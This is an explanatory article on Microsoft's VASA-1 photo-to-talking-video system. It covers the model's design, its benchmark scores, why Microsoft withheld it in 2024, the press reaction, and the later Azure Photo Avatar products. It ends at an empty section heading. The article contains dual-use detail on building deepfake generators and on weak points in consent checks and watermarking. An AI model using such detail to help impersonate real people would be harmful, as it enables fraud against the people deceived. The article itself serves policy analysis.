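# Microsoft's VASA-1 talking-face generator: why it was withheld in April 2024 and what followed

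## What is VASA-1, and how does it make a photo talk?

VASA-1 is an AI system that turns one photo of a face and one recording of speech into a talking-head video, in which that face speaks the recorded words. Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research lab in Beijing, presented it on 16 April 2024. The name comes from "visual affective skills", the researchers' term for the expressions, glances and head movements that make a speaking face look alive. The system is audio-driven, meaning that the lips, expression and head movement follow the sound, so nobody has to film an actor.

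The photo and voice need not belong to the same person, so they are enough to make a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Microsoft's demonstrations avoided living people. In the best-known clip, as TIME reported, Leonardo's Mona Lisa performs "Paparazzi", a rap that the actor Anne Hathaway wrote and performed on Conan O'Brien's talk show in 2011. Every other portrait was synthetic, made with the image generators StyleGAN2 and DALL·E 3. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *VASA-1*, the paper that describes the system, that its photorealistic portraits all show people who do not exist, although TIME described some of the clips as made from real photos.

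The first version of the paper came out with the demonstrations in April. Xu and colleagues presented the work as a talk at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference version also covers the resources used for training, an experiment with less data and a detector for the system's own fakes.

### Splitting a face into codes

VASA-1 produces video frames of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 pixels each. Most of what a frame shows is already in the photo, so generating every pixel afresh would waste a lot of computing. VASA-1 instead works on latent codes, which are short lists of numbers in which a network stores one aspect of an image, such as head pose or expression. *Expressive Synthetic Talking Heads*, an explainer from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, points out that expression and head position change when a person speaks, while the shape of the face and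 head does not. The system can therefore compute the fixed part once, from the photo, and generate only the moving part.

Four encoders, which are networks that turn an image into codes, do the splitting:

- The first builds a 3D appearance volume, a block of numbers laid out in three dimensions that holds what the face looks like in a standard position.
- The second produces an identity code for whose face it is.
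- The third produces a code for head pose.
- The fourth produces a code for facial dynamics, which covers lips, expression, gaze and blinking together.

A decoder reverses the process. It bends the appearance volume into the required pose and expression and renders the frame.

Xu and colleagues adapted this layout from MegaPortraits, an earlier system for transferring one person's movements to another's portrait, and found that information meant for one of its codes leaked into another. This happens because people often tilt their heads when their mouths are skewed, and tend to turn their heads towards whatever they are looking at. A network that only has to reproduce frames can store a sideways glance in the pose code without being penalized. The glance is then lost when the system combines that expression with a different pose.

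To keep the codes for head pose and expression separate, Xu and colleagues swapped them during training. From two frames of the same video, A and B, the decoder renders the person with A's head pose and B's expression twice, once by replacing the pose in B and once by replacing the expression in A. If the codes are fully separate, the two pictures must be identical, so training penalises any difference between them. Without this penalty, subtle movements such as side glances and lopsided lips transferred poorly from one face to another, though the researchers show this only with sample pictures.

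A second penalty protects identity. The system puts one person's movements onto another person's face, and a face-recognition network measures how closely the result resembles the face's owner. On 5,400 clips made with 108 people from the test data, this penalty raised the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Generating the motion from sound

Once trained, the encoders can convert any video of someone speaking into a sequence of pose and dynamics codes, which is paired with the video's soundtrack. A second network learns from these pairs to generate the codes from sound. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible result remains. The randomness is useful because a person can speak the same sentence with many different head movements, and a network that always produces the same output for a given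 recording tends towards a lifeless average of them. The network is a small transformer, the architecture that underlies large language models. It receives the recording as a series of audio features from Wav2Vec2, a ready-made speech network.

Training minimises a single quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,X^0,\,C}\;\lVert X^0 - H(X^t, t, C)\rVert^2$$

Training adds noise to a real sequence of movements and teaches the network to restore it with the help of the audio. $X^0$ is the true sequence of pose and dynamics codes from a real clip, and $X^t$ is the same sequence after $t$ steps of added noise, with $t$ drawn at random between 1 and a fixed maximum. $C$ stands for the conditions, above all the audio, and $H$ is the transformer, which estimates the clean sequence. The squared double bars measure how far the estimate is from the true sequence, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clips and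 noise levels.

The conditions also include optional controls for gaze direction, distance from the camera and an emotion offset. The offset can strengthen or moderately change the emotion already in the voice, but Xu and colleagues did not design it to pair a cheerful face with an angry voice. Another condition is the last few frames of the previous window's motion, which lets the system process a long recording window by window without a visible join. Finally, the decoder combines the generated codes with the appearance and identity from the photo and renders the video.

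VASA-1's new step was to put every facial movement into one code and generate it jointly with the head pose. Earlier systems handled parts of the motion separately. SadTalker, one of three systems Xu and colleagues compared with VASA-1, used one network for the lips and another for the head pose, and drew the blinks from a random variable. Given the same recording, it always produced the same eyebrows, gaze and expression. Xu and colleagues found the faces in earlier work rigid and unconvincing, they say because researchers had concentrated on accurate lip sync and largely neglected expression. They credit VASA-1's unified design with its varied and lifelike results.

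It is hard to say how much this step contributed by itself, because none of the paper's experiments compares VASA-1 with a variant that uses the same codes but has separate generators for lips, eyes and head. The gains over SadTalker could be due as much to the cleaner codes.

The method also worked on material outside its training data, including paintings, singing and non-English speech. The Mona Lisa clip combines two of these. *VASA-3D* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reused the motion codes to drive three-dimensional head models.

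### The scores of 2024

Xu and colleagues tested VASA-1 on two sets of real footage, giving it the audio and comparing the generated videos with the originals. The first set has 460 clips of 46 people from VoxCeleb2, a public collection of talking-face videos. Most of the clips are interviews and news reports of 5 to 15 seconds. The second set, which they named OneMin-32, has 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly from online coaching sessions and lectures, where speaking styles vary more. They compared VASA-1 with SadTalker and two older systems, MakeItTalk, which animates a set of facial landmarks, and Audio2Head, which predicts head poses first and then uses those and the audio to generate the rest of the motion.

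| | Lip sync, VoxCeleb2 | Lip sync, OneMin-32 | Head motion, VoxCeleb2 | Head motion, OneMin-32 | FVD, OneMin-32 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | 4.18 | −0.12 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 304.83 |
| Audio2Head | 6.17 | 5.99 | 0.260 | 0.239 | 209.77 |
| SadTalker | 5.84 | 5.50 | 0.275 | 0.252 | 214.51 |
| VASA-1 | 8.84 | 7.96 | 0.304 | 0.316 | 105.88 |
| VASA-1, a tenth of the data | 8.82 | 7.99 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 147.40 |
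| Real video | 7.64 | 7.19 | 0.505 | 0.405 | 29.25 |

The lip-sync score comes from SyncNet, a network that rates how well mouth movements fit the sound. Head motion is the average change in head angle from one frame to the next. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses a trained network to extract features from a batch of generated clips and a batch of real ones, then compares the statistics of those features.

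VASA-1's lip sync scores higher than that of real people because of a technique called classifier-free guidance. While generating, the system computes the motion both with and without the audio, then pushes the result further in the direction the audio moved it. Without this audio guidance, the lip-sync score on the one-minute clips was about 7.1, just under real video. The standard setting raised it to 7.96, and a push four times as strong raised it to 8.30. At high settings, however, Xu and colleagues saw exaggerated mouth movements on loud sounds and a jittering head in rapid speech. A score above the human one means that the lips track the sound more tightly than human lips do, which looks less natural past some point.

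VASA-1 was weaker at head movement. Its heads moved more than its rivals' but clearly less than real ones, and their movement matched the speech less closely than in real video. On a measure that Xu and colleagues built to test this match, VASA-1 scored 0.465 on the one-minute clips, compared with 0.383 for SadTalker and 0.559 for real video.

The gap between VASA-1 and real footage was even larger on video quality. VASA-1's FVD was half that of its nearest rival, but at 105.88 it was still more than three and a half times the 29.25 of real footage. Real footage does not score zero, presumably because any two batches of clips differ somewhat. The measurement may slightly overstate VASA-1's quality, since it used frames shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, less than a fifth of the pixels in the actual output, and shrinking can hide small faults. Xu and colleagues report that skin texture can appear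 stuck in place while the head moves, because the system has no explicit 3D model of the face. They also note that it does not model the independent movement of hair and clothing, and that it shows nothing below the torso.

### Whether people could tell

None of these scores measures whether viewers would mistake a VASA-1 video for a real one, and Xu and colleagues report no test of that in the main text or appendix. The omission is a little surprising, as researchers had run such tests before. *If Mona Lisa Could Talk*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI piece, describes an older system that also animated the Mona Lisa. The system's developers asked people to tell real from fake, and once the system had been tuned on 32 photos of a person, people did no better than guessing.

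The appendix does include a machine test. Xu and colleagues trained a network to tell real videos from VASA-1's, and it was right 97.8% of the time. That is a good result for a detector trained on the same generator it is tested on, but such skill transfers badly. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026), in *BabelFake*, tested detectors on fakes from eleven video generators. Detectors trained on the same collection did well, but the best of those trained on other material scored 79.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

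*A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (Cutler, Naderi and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study from later in 2024, is the closest thing to a human evaluation of VASA-1 itself. Crowd workers rated about twenty kinds of avatar, including VASA-1, on realism, trust, creepiness and other qualities, as if for a work meeting. No avatar matched real video for realism. The workers were judging a "representation" and were not asked to spot fakes, so the study does not show how often VASA-1 would deceive someone who was not on guard. It does give a reason to distrust FVD, because across eight of the avatar models the correlation between FVD and rated realism was only −0.09, where a perfect match would be −1.

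The 2024 numbers are now out of date. In the October 2026 benchmark, which did not include VASA-1, Segna and colleagues also showed clips to 51 people. Viewers rated clips from AvatarForcing, a 2026 system that does the same job as VASA-1 from one still image and a recording, as real or probably real 47.5% of the time. The figure for genuine recordings was 87.6%. For UniAVGen, another audio-driven system from 2025, it was only 26.4%, so recent systems still don't reliably produce convincing results.

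### Speed, cost and data

VASA-1 was faster than other diffusion-based systems of early 2024, which generated whole video frames. On a desktop PC with a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, it streams 40 frames a second after an initial delay of 170 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live conversation. When it processes a finished recording all at once, it reaches 45 frames a second.

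VASA-1 is also small, at about 229 million parameters. Xu and colleagues put the encoders and decoder at about 200 million and the motion generator at about 29 million. Training the face model took around 7 days on a workstation with four RTX A6000 cards, or 28 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one card running for a day). The motion generator took around 3 more days. If it ran on the same machine, which Xu and colleagues don't specify, that adds 12 GPU-days, for a total of about 40. Failed attempts and earlier experiments would add to this, but a university group could afford a training run of this size.

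Microsoft published VASA-1's design but not its weights, the numbers a model learns during training. It also said it had no plans to release an API, which would let outside developers use the model while it stayed on Microsoft's servers. The design can't run without weights, so an outsider would have to train a new set to use it.

Data would have been less of an obstacle than one might assume from the size of the training set. The full set had roughly 500,000 clips of 2 to 10 seconds, some from the public VoxCeleb2 dataset and the rest from a private collection of about 3,500 people. Xu and colleagues also trained a motion generator on a tenth of the clips. They reduced the data only for this second stage, so the encoders had presumably still learned from their usual data. Lip sync hardly changed, and FVD rose to 147.40, still much better than the three rivals' scores. They write that the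 reduced model also outperformed earlier methods on motion intensity, but this is inconsistent with their table, where its head-motion score was 0.229 on both test sets, below SadTalker and Audio2Head and above only MakeItTalk. Head movements matched the speech almost as well as with the full data, but the heads moved less.

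## Why did Microsoft withhold VASA-1, and how did people react?

Microsoft explained its decision in a three-paragraph statement at the bottom of the VASA-1 project page. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 AI video generation system can make lifelike avatars*, the statement was headed "Risks and responsible AI considerations". Journalists quoted it widely and added their own reasons for the decision.

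### The statement of April 2024

The only danger Microsoft named was impersonation. It wrote that it did not intend to deceive anyone, but that people could misuse VASA-1 to impersonate others, "like other related content generation techniques". Microsoft did not claim that VASA-1 was unusually dangerous, although by the company's own measurements it outperformed the rival systems tested. In a note at the top of the page, Microsoft also wrote that the researchers were "NOT impersonating any person in the real world".

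Microsoft also said that the videos still contained "identifiable artifacts", meaning visible faults that can give a fake away, and that a measurable gap separated them from real footage. The published scores do show that gap, but Microsoft did not explain on the page which faults a viewer should look for. Any reassurance was also temporary, since the research aimed to remove such faults. Microsoft added that it was interested in using the technique to improve forgery detection, but in April it had no project or partner for that work.

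Microsoft cited several benefits to weigh against the risk, namely fairer access to education, help for people who have difficulty communicating, and companionship or therapeutic support. Xu and colleagues tested none of these. The paper's introduction instead cites work on other technology, including a DeepBrain AI press release about an avatar for people with disabilities and an article on avatar therapy for people who hear hostile voices. Avatars may well help such people, but that doesn't mean they need one that can be made from a photo of anybody, which is the feature that makes impersonation possible. According to heise online's *VASA*, the team was nevertheless convinced that the potential benefits justified the research, though whether to release the model was a separate question.

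Microsoft wrote that it had no plans to release a demo, an API, a product or further implementation details until it was "certain that the technology will be used responsibly and in accordance with proper regulations". Taken literally, this condition is nearly impossible to meet, because no company can be certain what strangers will do with a tool. In practice, Microsoft was free to decide when the condition was met, since it set no test or date and named no outside body to judge. Saying it had "no plans" was also weaker than promising not to release the tool. Meta had been more specific about Voicebox, its withheld speech generator. The Stack reported that Meta would wait until synthetic speech was easier to detect, which outsiders can at least measure.

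"Proper regulations" is ambiguous too. Microsoft may have meant that users must obey existing laws, or that governments must first pass adequate ones. If it was waiting for new laws, it could wait a long time in the United States. TIME reported that ten states had criminalised deepfakes but federal law had not, and that several bills were before Congress.

The release condition appears only on the project page. Quartz attributed it to the paper, but it is in neither the April version nor the conference version. Apart from that omission, the April version's section on social impact matches the page almost word for word. For the conference version, Xu and colleagues moved the section to an appendix and replaced a statement of interest in forgery detection with a description of work in progress. Besides the detector for VASA-1's own videos, they were training general forgery detectors partly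 on VASA-1 clips. They reported an "obvious improvement" in the detectors' generality, presumably meaning their performance on fakes from other generators, but gave no figures.

### What Microsoft published and what it kept

A specialist could learn a good deal from the paper about how to build VASA-1, but could not run it.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Face encoders and decoder | Layout, adapted from MegaPortraits; main training penalties | Code and weights |
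| Motion generator | Training objective, network size (8 layers), guidance settings, number of denoising steps (50) | Code and weights |
| Training data | Name of the public dataset, VoxCeleb2, with about 6,000 people; size of the private collection | The private collection itself |
| Results | Scores, comparisons and selected clips | Any demo, API or product for making new clips |

In April, Microsoft said it had no plans to release "additional implementation details," among other things, but the conference version of the paper contains several, including the training hardware and times. Nothing in that version suggests that the company had by then become certain the technology would be used responsibly. The added details would help an imitator because they show how little computing power the training needed.

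Xu and colleagues gave a talk on VASA-1 at NeurIPS on 11 December 2024. The conference reserves talks for a small share of the papers it accepts, so the missing code evidently did not count heavily against this one. Other people in the field did want code. In *Scale Is All You Need for Lip-Sync?*, Saunders (2024) called VASA-1 and EMO, a similar system from Alibaba, "crazy good" and pointed to the more than 200 entries on EMO's page at the code-sharing site GitHub "begging for code release".

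### Were the 2024 elections a reason?

Journalists connected the decision to withhold VASA-1 with elections. Quartz wrote that holding it back was "probably a good idea" because of the scams it would make possible, and added that the US presidential election was seven months away. Microsoft's statement and the matching passages in the two versions of the paper do not mention elections.

Windows Report's *VASA-1 could become the main generator for deepfakes* claimed in its full headline that such deepfakes would "make or break elections", and recalled Microsoft's warnings that Russian and Chinese hackers were using similar tools to influence American elections. SiliconANGLE (2024) imagined someone uploading a headshot of Donald Trump with a clip of his voice. The Stack saw "vast potential" for political abuse, cybercrime and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access).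 Quartz, Windows Report and The Stack quoted nobody at Microsoft who gave elections as a reason for withholding VASA-1.

It was still natural to guess that Microsoft withheld VASA-1 because of the elections. In February 2024 the company had joined other technology companies in an accord against the deceptive use of AI in elections. *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a Microsoft policy paper, lists carrying out the company's commitments under the accord among its measures against abuse. Microsoft was clearly concerned about election deepfakes, but this is not evidence of why it withheld VASA-1.

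The timing also suggests that the election was not the main reason. Microsoft gave no release date in April, and it did not bring VASA-1 to its products until September 2025, ten months after the vote. The election may still have made the company more careful, since a scandal over a fake candidate would have been especially damaging that year.

Microsoft's word "impersonating" applies to fraud at least as well. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered VASA-1 Could Enable Webcam-Free Video Calls* connected VASA-1 with rules that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, was considering against impersonating individuals. American consumers had lost a record $10 billion to fraud in 2023, though that figure includes fraud that didn't involve AI.

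The idea that VASA-1 was too good to release also came from the press, in a 20 April headline in The Register, a technology news site. The headline is preserved in Best of AI's *Microsoft teases deepfake AI that's too good to release* (2024). Microsoft had written nearly the opposite, that its videos still fell short of real ones.

### The reaction

One X post that included VASA-1's rapping Mona Lisa reached seven million views in about three days. TIME found responses ranging from laughter to horror, and one commenter asked, "Why does this need to exist?" Journalists quoted by name, among others, executives whose companies had a stake in the matter. No named video forensics specialist appears in the TIME or Quartz reports or in CNN's *The Mona Lisa rapping?*, so the coverage is better evidence of what people feared than of how well VASA-1 could deceive them.

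Much of the alarm was about how little the system needs to make a deepfake. Chen, in *Microsoft’s New AI Makes Convincing Deepfakes Worryingly Easy*, found the project disconcerting even though the public had no access to it. Creative Bloq headlined its article *Microsoft's new AI tool is a deepfake nightmare machine*. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it*, a public release would let "just about anyone" make a deepfake, and such videos might trick facial-recognition systems. Chris Savage, chief executive of the video-marketing platform Wistia, worried about job interviews, asking in PYMNTS how an employer could be sure who an applicant was, or how an applicant could be sure the company was legitimate.

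Some reports made VASA-1 sound easier to use than it was. Windows Report said it had a simple interface that anyone could operate, but Microsoft had released no interface. Biometric Update listed a text script among its inputs, which suggests that a forger could just type the words, but a forger who wanted new words in the victim's voice would first have to clone the voice with another tool.

SadTalker and MakeItTalk could already animate a single photo from an audio recording. VASA-1 improved on their quality and speed. That is still a good reason to worry, because voice generators were already easy to find and the stiffness of older talking heads had helped viewers recognize them as fake.

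Other people saw good uses for it. Kevin Surace, chair of the biometric authentication company Token, told The Register that the prospects for personalised email and business mass communication were "fabulous". He also liked the idea of animating old pictures. Savage said companies mostly used AI-generated video for internal education, where it could improve communication, but he thought removing the human element would make the content harder to trust. The Stack pointed out that some employers already used avatars to screen job applicants, and that China and India had AI news anchors.

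None of these uses requires animating a person without consent, so a service restricted to approved customers could provide most of them. Surace's personalised mass messages are a harder case, because fraudsters would want to send them too.

Several reporters doubted that the videos were as lifelike as Microsoft suggested. Quartz found the teeth cartoonish, especially in slow motion. The teeth were less noticeable in the clips of men, perhaps because the men opened their mouths less. CNN noticed infrequent blinking and exaggerated eyebrow movements. Xu and colleagues mention none of these faults among their system's limitations, so the reporters' observations add detail to Microsoft's vague admission about artifacts.

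But the reporters knew the clips were fake and were looking for mistakes, unlike someone who takes an unexpected video call from a relative. Biometric Update thought most casual viewers would never question many of the clips. This was also an impression, as it wasn't based on a test of viewers.

A sharper criticism was that Microsoft was inconsistent. Biometric Update reported that unnamed observers compared building such a tool and then warning against deepfakes to inventing dynamite and warning that it might blow things up. VASA-1's design partly supports this criticism, because Xu and colleagues trained the system to accept any face and preserve the person's likeness, both of which a forger needs.

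However, virtual characters also need a stable face, and dynamite had legitimate uses in mines and quarries. Microsoft also took more care in its demonstrations than some reports suggested. Biometric Update wrongly wrote that the samples included "real humans", and TIME made a similar error. Shibu wrote in *Microsoft’s New AI Can Make Photographs Sing and Talk* that Microsoft had trained the model on AI-generated images, but the training footage showed thousands of real people.

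Microsoft's best answer to the charge of inconsistency is that building a generator helps to build detectors. The improvement that Xu and colleagues reported supports this, but they gave no figures, so the support is limited. But withholding the model reduced the benefit, because researchers elsewhere could not generate VASA-1 clips to train their own detectors.

Some commentators expected imitators. BGR predicted in *Microsoft VASA-1 AI Turns Photos Into Lifelike Talking Videos, And It's Insane* that if Microsoft had built such a system, others must be working on one. Others already were, as Xu and colleagues cite EMO and another audio-driven system, AniPortrait, as concurrent work. Windows Report thought that experienced criminals could make a malicious version.

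Withholding can still make sense when others are likely to catch up, because a delay gives lawmakers, the public and developers of detection tools time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses the time. In its statement, Microsoft didn't estimate how long the delay would last, and it said little about how the time would be used beyond its interest in forgery detection.

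Surace was the most pessimistic about regulation, which he told The Register would be "impossible in any case" because so much of the field was open source. He also said that Microsoft and others were holding back until they had worked out "the privacy and usage issues". If Microsoft was waiting for laws that could keep such tools out of the wrong hands, his view implied that it would never release VASA-1.

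Another Microsoft release that month supports part of his case. Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-source language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and it soon spread across the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copies. VASA-1's weights had never left Microsoft, so this is an argument for settling any doubts before releasing them.

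Surace's argument also assumes that regulators must control who has the tool. Laws against fraud and impersonation apply to what someone does with a video, whichever program made it. Enforcing them against anonymous offenders abroad is hard, but that is true of most online fraud, and few people think this makes fraud laws useless.

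## Did VASA-1 stay out of public hands?

Microsoft kept VASA-1 out of its products for about 17 months, then gave customers access in stages. By November 2025, customers of Azure, the company's cloud service, could use the model to animate a stock face, and selected customers could animate a face of their choosing. The model runs on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft did not offer its weights for download in any of the product announcements. Meanwhile, other developers built systems that do the same job, and at least one team gave its system away.

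### From stock faces to custom ones

The first product linked to VASA-1 was Copilot Portraits, which Microsoft launched on 29 September 2025. It gives Copilot, the company's AI assistant, an animated face during voice conversations. Microsoft does not name the underlying model in its announcement, *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, but it does describe tight limits on the product. Users chose from 40 ready-made portraits, stylised so that they would not look like photographs. Only a limited group of adults in Canada, the UK and the US had access. Microsoft capped the time per session and per day, and showed users clear signs that they were talking to an AI.

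Users could only pick from Microsoft's portraits, so they could not use the feature to impersonate a person of their choice. Microsoft said the time limits were meant to encourage "healthy usage", presumably because people might spend too long with a companion that has a face.

Photo Avatar went much further in making VASA-1 available to the public. *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry* (DONGLI, 2025), a post of 20 November on a Microsoft developer blog, announced it as "powered by Microsoft Research's VASA-1 model". The feature is part of Azure Speech, a set of speech services for businesses, and it entered public preview, which lets customers try a feature before Microsoft considers it finished. It came with 30 standard faces. Customers could also get a custom avatar made from a single image, whereas Microsoft's older video avatars required a long video shoot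 and a complex training process.

DONGLI presented one early customer, Bahrain's national airline Gulf Air, which used photo avatars as virtual assistants in training sessions for pilots, cabin crew and engineers.

The standard photo avatars made VASA-1 available to the most people. According to documentation from February 2026, Microsoft licensed them as part of an ordinary Azure subscription and restricted access only to custom photo avatars. A standard avatar can't be used to impersonate a particular victim, but a fraudster could use one to pose as an invented recruiter or investment adviser. Microsoft does not vet these customers' plans in advance, so it relies on its terms of use and code of conduct to prevent such misuse.

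Customers still do not receive the model itself. Developers select it by setting a photo avatar's base model to "vasa-1" in their code, as Microsoft's *How to use text to speech avatar with real-time synthesis* explains. Their program sends text to Microsoft's servers and gets a video stream back. Developers can move the head within the frame, rotate it or reduce its movements, but they cannot inspect or retrain the model. Microsoft also gives away sample code for Photo Avatar. *Building Knowledge-Grounded Conversational AI Agents with Azure Speech Photo Avatars* (mhadiputro, 2026) describes a free application that uses a company's documents to answer questions, but the application has to call Azure Speech for the talking face.

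Hosting lets Microsoft turn customers away, mark the output and change the rules later. The hosted version is also more limited than the research system. VASA-1 accepted any recording of speech, but the feature's entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Azure-Speech-Text-to-speech-Avatar*, lists text as the only input. Azure reads the text out in a standard voice or a custom one, which customers must apply for separately. A forger who had cloned a victim's voice elsewhere would therefore have no obvious way to feed it in. The forger could replace the soundtrack afterwards, but the new speech would have to match the timing of the lips.

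### Who may animate a real person

Custom avatars carry the danger that Microsoft named in 2024, and the company at first controlled them closely. According to Microsoft's February 2026 documentation, customers had to apply, and access depended on who they were and what they wanted the avatar for. If the photo showed a real person, that person had to record a video of themselves reading out a consent statement. Microsoft then set up the avatar manually.

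In *Custom Avatar*, a question posted on Microsoft's support forum in May 2026, Amrutha M (2026) reported having applied and heard nothing. One moderator replied that approval typically took one to two weeks, sometimes longer. Another wrote on 28 May that only "managed" customers, those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, could have custom avatars. The second moderator quoted policy text about custom voices, which is weaker evidence about avatars than the moderator's own statement.

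Six days later Microsoft dropped the manual step. Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026), a notice of 3 June, announced that enterprise customers could now create custom photo avatars themselves in a web portal. This would take hours instead of weeks, and Microsoft said the old process had limited avatar creation to "a small number of partners". The notice did not mention consent or eligibility, so a reader could easily have concluded that both requirements no longer applied.

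They had not. Microsoft's 30 October 2026 post, *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes*, contains the later rules and also appears on the company's *azure speech* page.

| Custom photo avatars | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Application required; access depends on eligibility and intended use | Eligibility requirements and access approval remain |
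| Consent | Video statement required if the photo shows a real person | Authorised photo and a consent video of the person pictured |
| Set-up | Manual process at Microsoft | Customer, in a web portal |

Microsoft does not say in the June notice or the October post whether the managed-customer rule still applies. In the October post, it does tell customers to disclose that the voice and face are synthetic. The avatar demonstrated there answers questions about Theodore Roosevelt, who died in 1919, but Microsoft gave it a stock face called Marcel and pointed out that Roosevelt was only the subject of the conversation. As in 2024, the company avoided making a real person appear to say things they had not said.

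The manual process, which Microsoft described as a bottleneck, was probably also a safeguard. An employee who prepares an avatar may recognise a politician in the photo or notice that the consent video shows somebody else. How much protection Microsoft lost by removing that step depends on how well the portal checks consent.

Microsoft has published details of such a check for its older video avatars. A July 2025 version of *How to create a custom text to speech avatar* says that Microsoft compares the spoken statement with a set script, and the speaker's face with randomly chosen footage of the person to be animated. Matching the face in a consent video to a single photo should be feasible too, but neither the June notice nor the October post describes such a match.

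A second possible gap is that in February 2026 Microsoft also accepted pictures of "virtual" humans, for which it required no consent video. A forger could try to pass off a stranger's photo as a computer-generated face, and image generators are now good enough to make that plausible. Synthesia, which sells a rival single-photo avatar, is stricter and refuses AI-generated images altogether. It requires the person in the photo to be the person in the consent video, and it bars celebrities, historical figures and the dead. Vyond's *Tips for Photo to Avatar* also rules out famous faces and minors, and mentions a consent statement that has to be verified. Consent checks are thus common among companies that never called their models too risky to release.

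### Can a viewer trace the video?

Microsoft also has two ways of marking avatar videos so that they can be identified after they have been made. One is a watermark, a hidden signal in the video that software can detect. In its July 2025 transparency note on the capabilities and proper use of its speech products, Microsoft says it watermarks avatar output automatically. Only approved users can check for the watermark, and they have to request the detection tool by email, so an ordinary person who receives a suspicious clip could not look for it.

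The other mark, called content credentials, is a signed record attached to a file of which service made the video and when. Anyone can read it on a public website. But Microsoft attaches it only to MP4 files that the service renders in one go. A live stream has no such record, and neither would a screen recording of it. Yet commentators in 2024 expected trouble in live conversations, such as job interviews.

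The marks probably apply to Photo Avatar, because it is part of Azure's avatar feature, which the transparency note and the documentation on content credentials both cover in general. However, the note is older than Photo Avatar, and the documentation does not mention photo avatars specifically.

### What became of the 2024 condition

Microsoft said in April 2024 that it had no plans for an API or a product until it was certain the technology would be used responsibly. It now has both, but in its announcements from September 2025 to November 2026 it didn't explain how it became certain or mention the earlier statement. DONGLI presented Photo Avatar as a quick way to give a voice assistant a face that suits the customer's brand.

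In February 2026, the project page still described VASA-1 as only a research demonstration, with no plan to release a product or an API. That same month, mhadiputro used Microsoft's own blog to show developers how to build with it. Anyone who checked the official page to find out whether the model was available would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't. Microsoft is more likely to have neglected the page than to have concealed the model's availability, because it advertised the VASA-1 name in its product posts.

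Whether Microsoft broke its word depends on how strictly one reads the condition. A consent video and an approved purpose make misuse harder, but they cannot make anyone certain it won't happen, and the company did not point to a new law that settled the matter. On a more generous reading, Microsoft meant it would wait until it had adequate controls. Limited access fits that reading fairly well, since it lets customers animate people who have agreed to it, while most of the harm that worried people in 2024 involved people who had not. Microsoft could have made this argument briefly when it launched Photo Avatar, which would have given outsiders a claim to test.

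The benefits Microsoft listed in 2024 have played a smaller part in its marketing. Its transparency note includes education and help for people with speech impairments among the approved uses of custom avatars, but the uses it promotes most are customer service, staff training and product advice.

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft announced new voice-agent features, including a public preview of a photo avatar based on VASA-2, a successor to VASA-1. Microsoft says VASA-2 animates the upper body rather than only the head, moves more naturally, and gives more control over expression.

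In another recent post, Microsoft describes an AI agent that joins Teams video meetings with a lifelike face. Microsoft suggests the agent could serve as a "digital twin" of a specific person, which it considers especially valuable for executives. It does not say which avatar model the agent uses. A live double of one's boss in a video meeting is very close to what a fraudster would want to produce. Microsoft relies on the executive's consent and the agent identifying itself as an AI to set the two apart, but these safeguards work only as long as the people in the meeting know to expect them.

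### Did others catch up?

As commentators had predicted in 2024, imitators soon followed. In November 2024, Cao, Wang, Shi and colleagues at the Chinese company JD Health published *JoyVASA*, which uses the same two-stage plan. For the first stage, separating appearance from movement, they built on LivePortrait, an open system for animating portraits. This spared the team much of the work that Microsoft's researchers had put into their encoders. They trained on private Chinese and public English recordings, and their system could animate animals as well as people. They released both code and weights.

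JoyVASA did not reproduce everything in VASA-1, and its developers left real-time performance and finer control of expression to future work. Outsiders could not compare the two systems' quality on the same clips because only Microsoft had VASA-1. But anyone with a suitable computer could download and use a system of the same general design, without an application or a consent video, seven months after Microsoft declined to release its own and a year before Photo Avatar.

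Microsoft's own researchers built on VASA-1 to make VASA-3D, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025. It turns one portrait into a three-dimensional head that speaks in real time and is visible from any angle. Xu and colleagues build the head from Gaussians, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour, and drive it with VASA-1's motion codes. They also use VASA-1 to make the training footage, because a single photo shows a face from only one angle and with only one expression. An outside team would need VASA-1 to repeat the work exactly. All the portraits in the paper again show people who do not exist.

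The commercial service HeyGen offers a personal avatar called Avatar 6, with the first video free and no credit card required. HeyGen advertises it as "84.4% indistinguishable from real footage", a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing what viewers had to decide and how often they accepted genuine footage. In the October 2026 study by Segna and colleagues, genuine recordings passed as real only 87.6% of the time. If HeyGen's figure measures the same thing, its avatars pass as real almost as often as genuine recordings do, but a different question or set of clips could easily produce a gap of this size or hide a larger one.

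The study by Segna and colleagues is better evidence, because the same viewers judged real and generated clips. They found AvatarForcing's clips much less convincing than the real ones. But they knew some clips were fake, which presumably made them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary call. Microsoft's product announcements contain no comparable figure for Photo Avatar or VASA-2, so nobody outside the company can say how often the version of VASA-1 that customers now use would fool someone.

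## How does the decision compare with other withheld voice and video generators?

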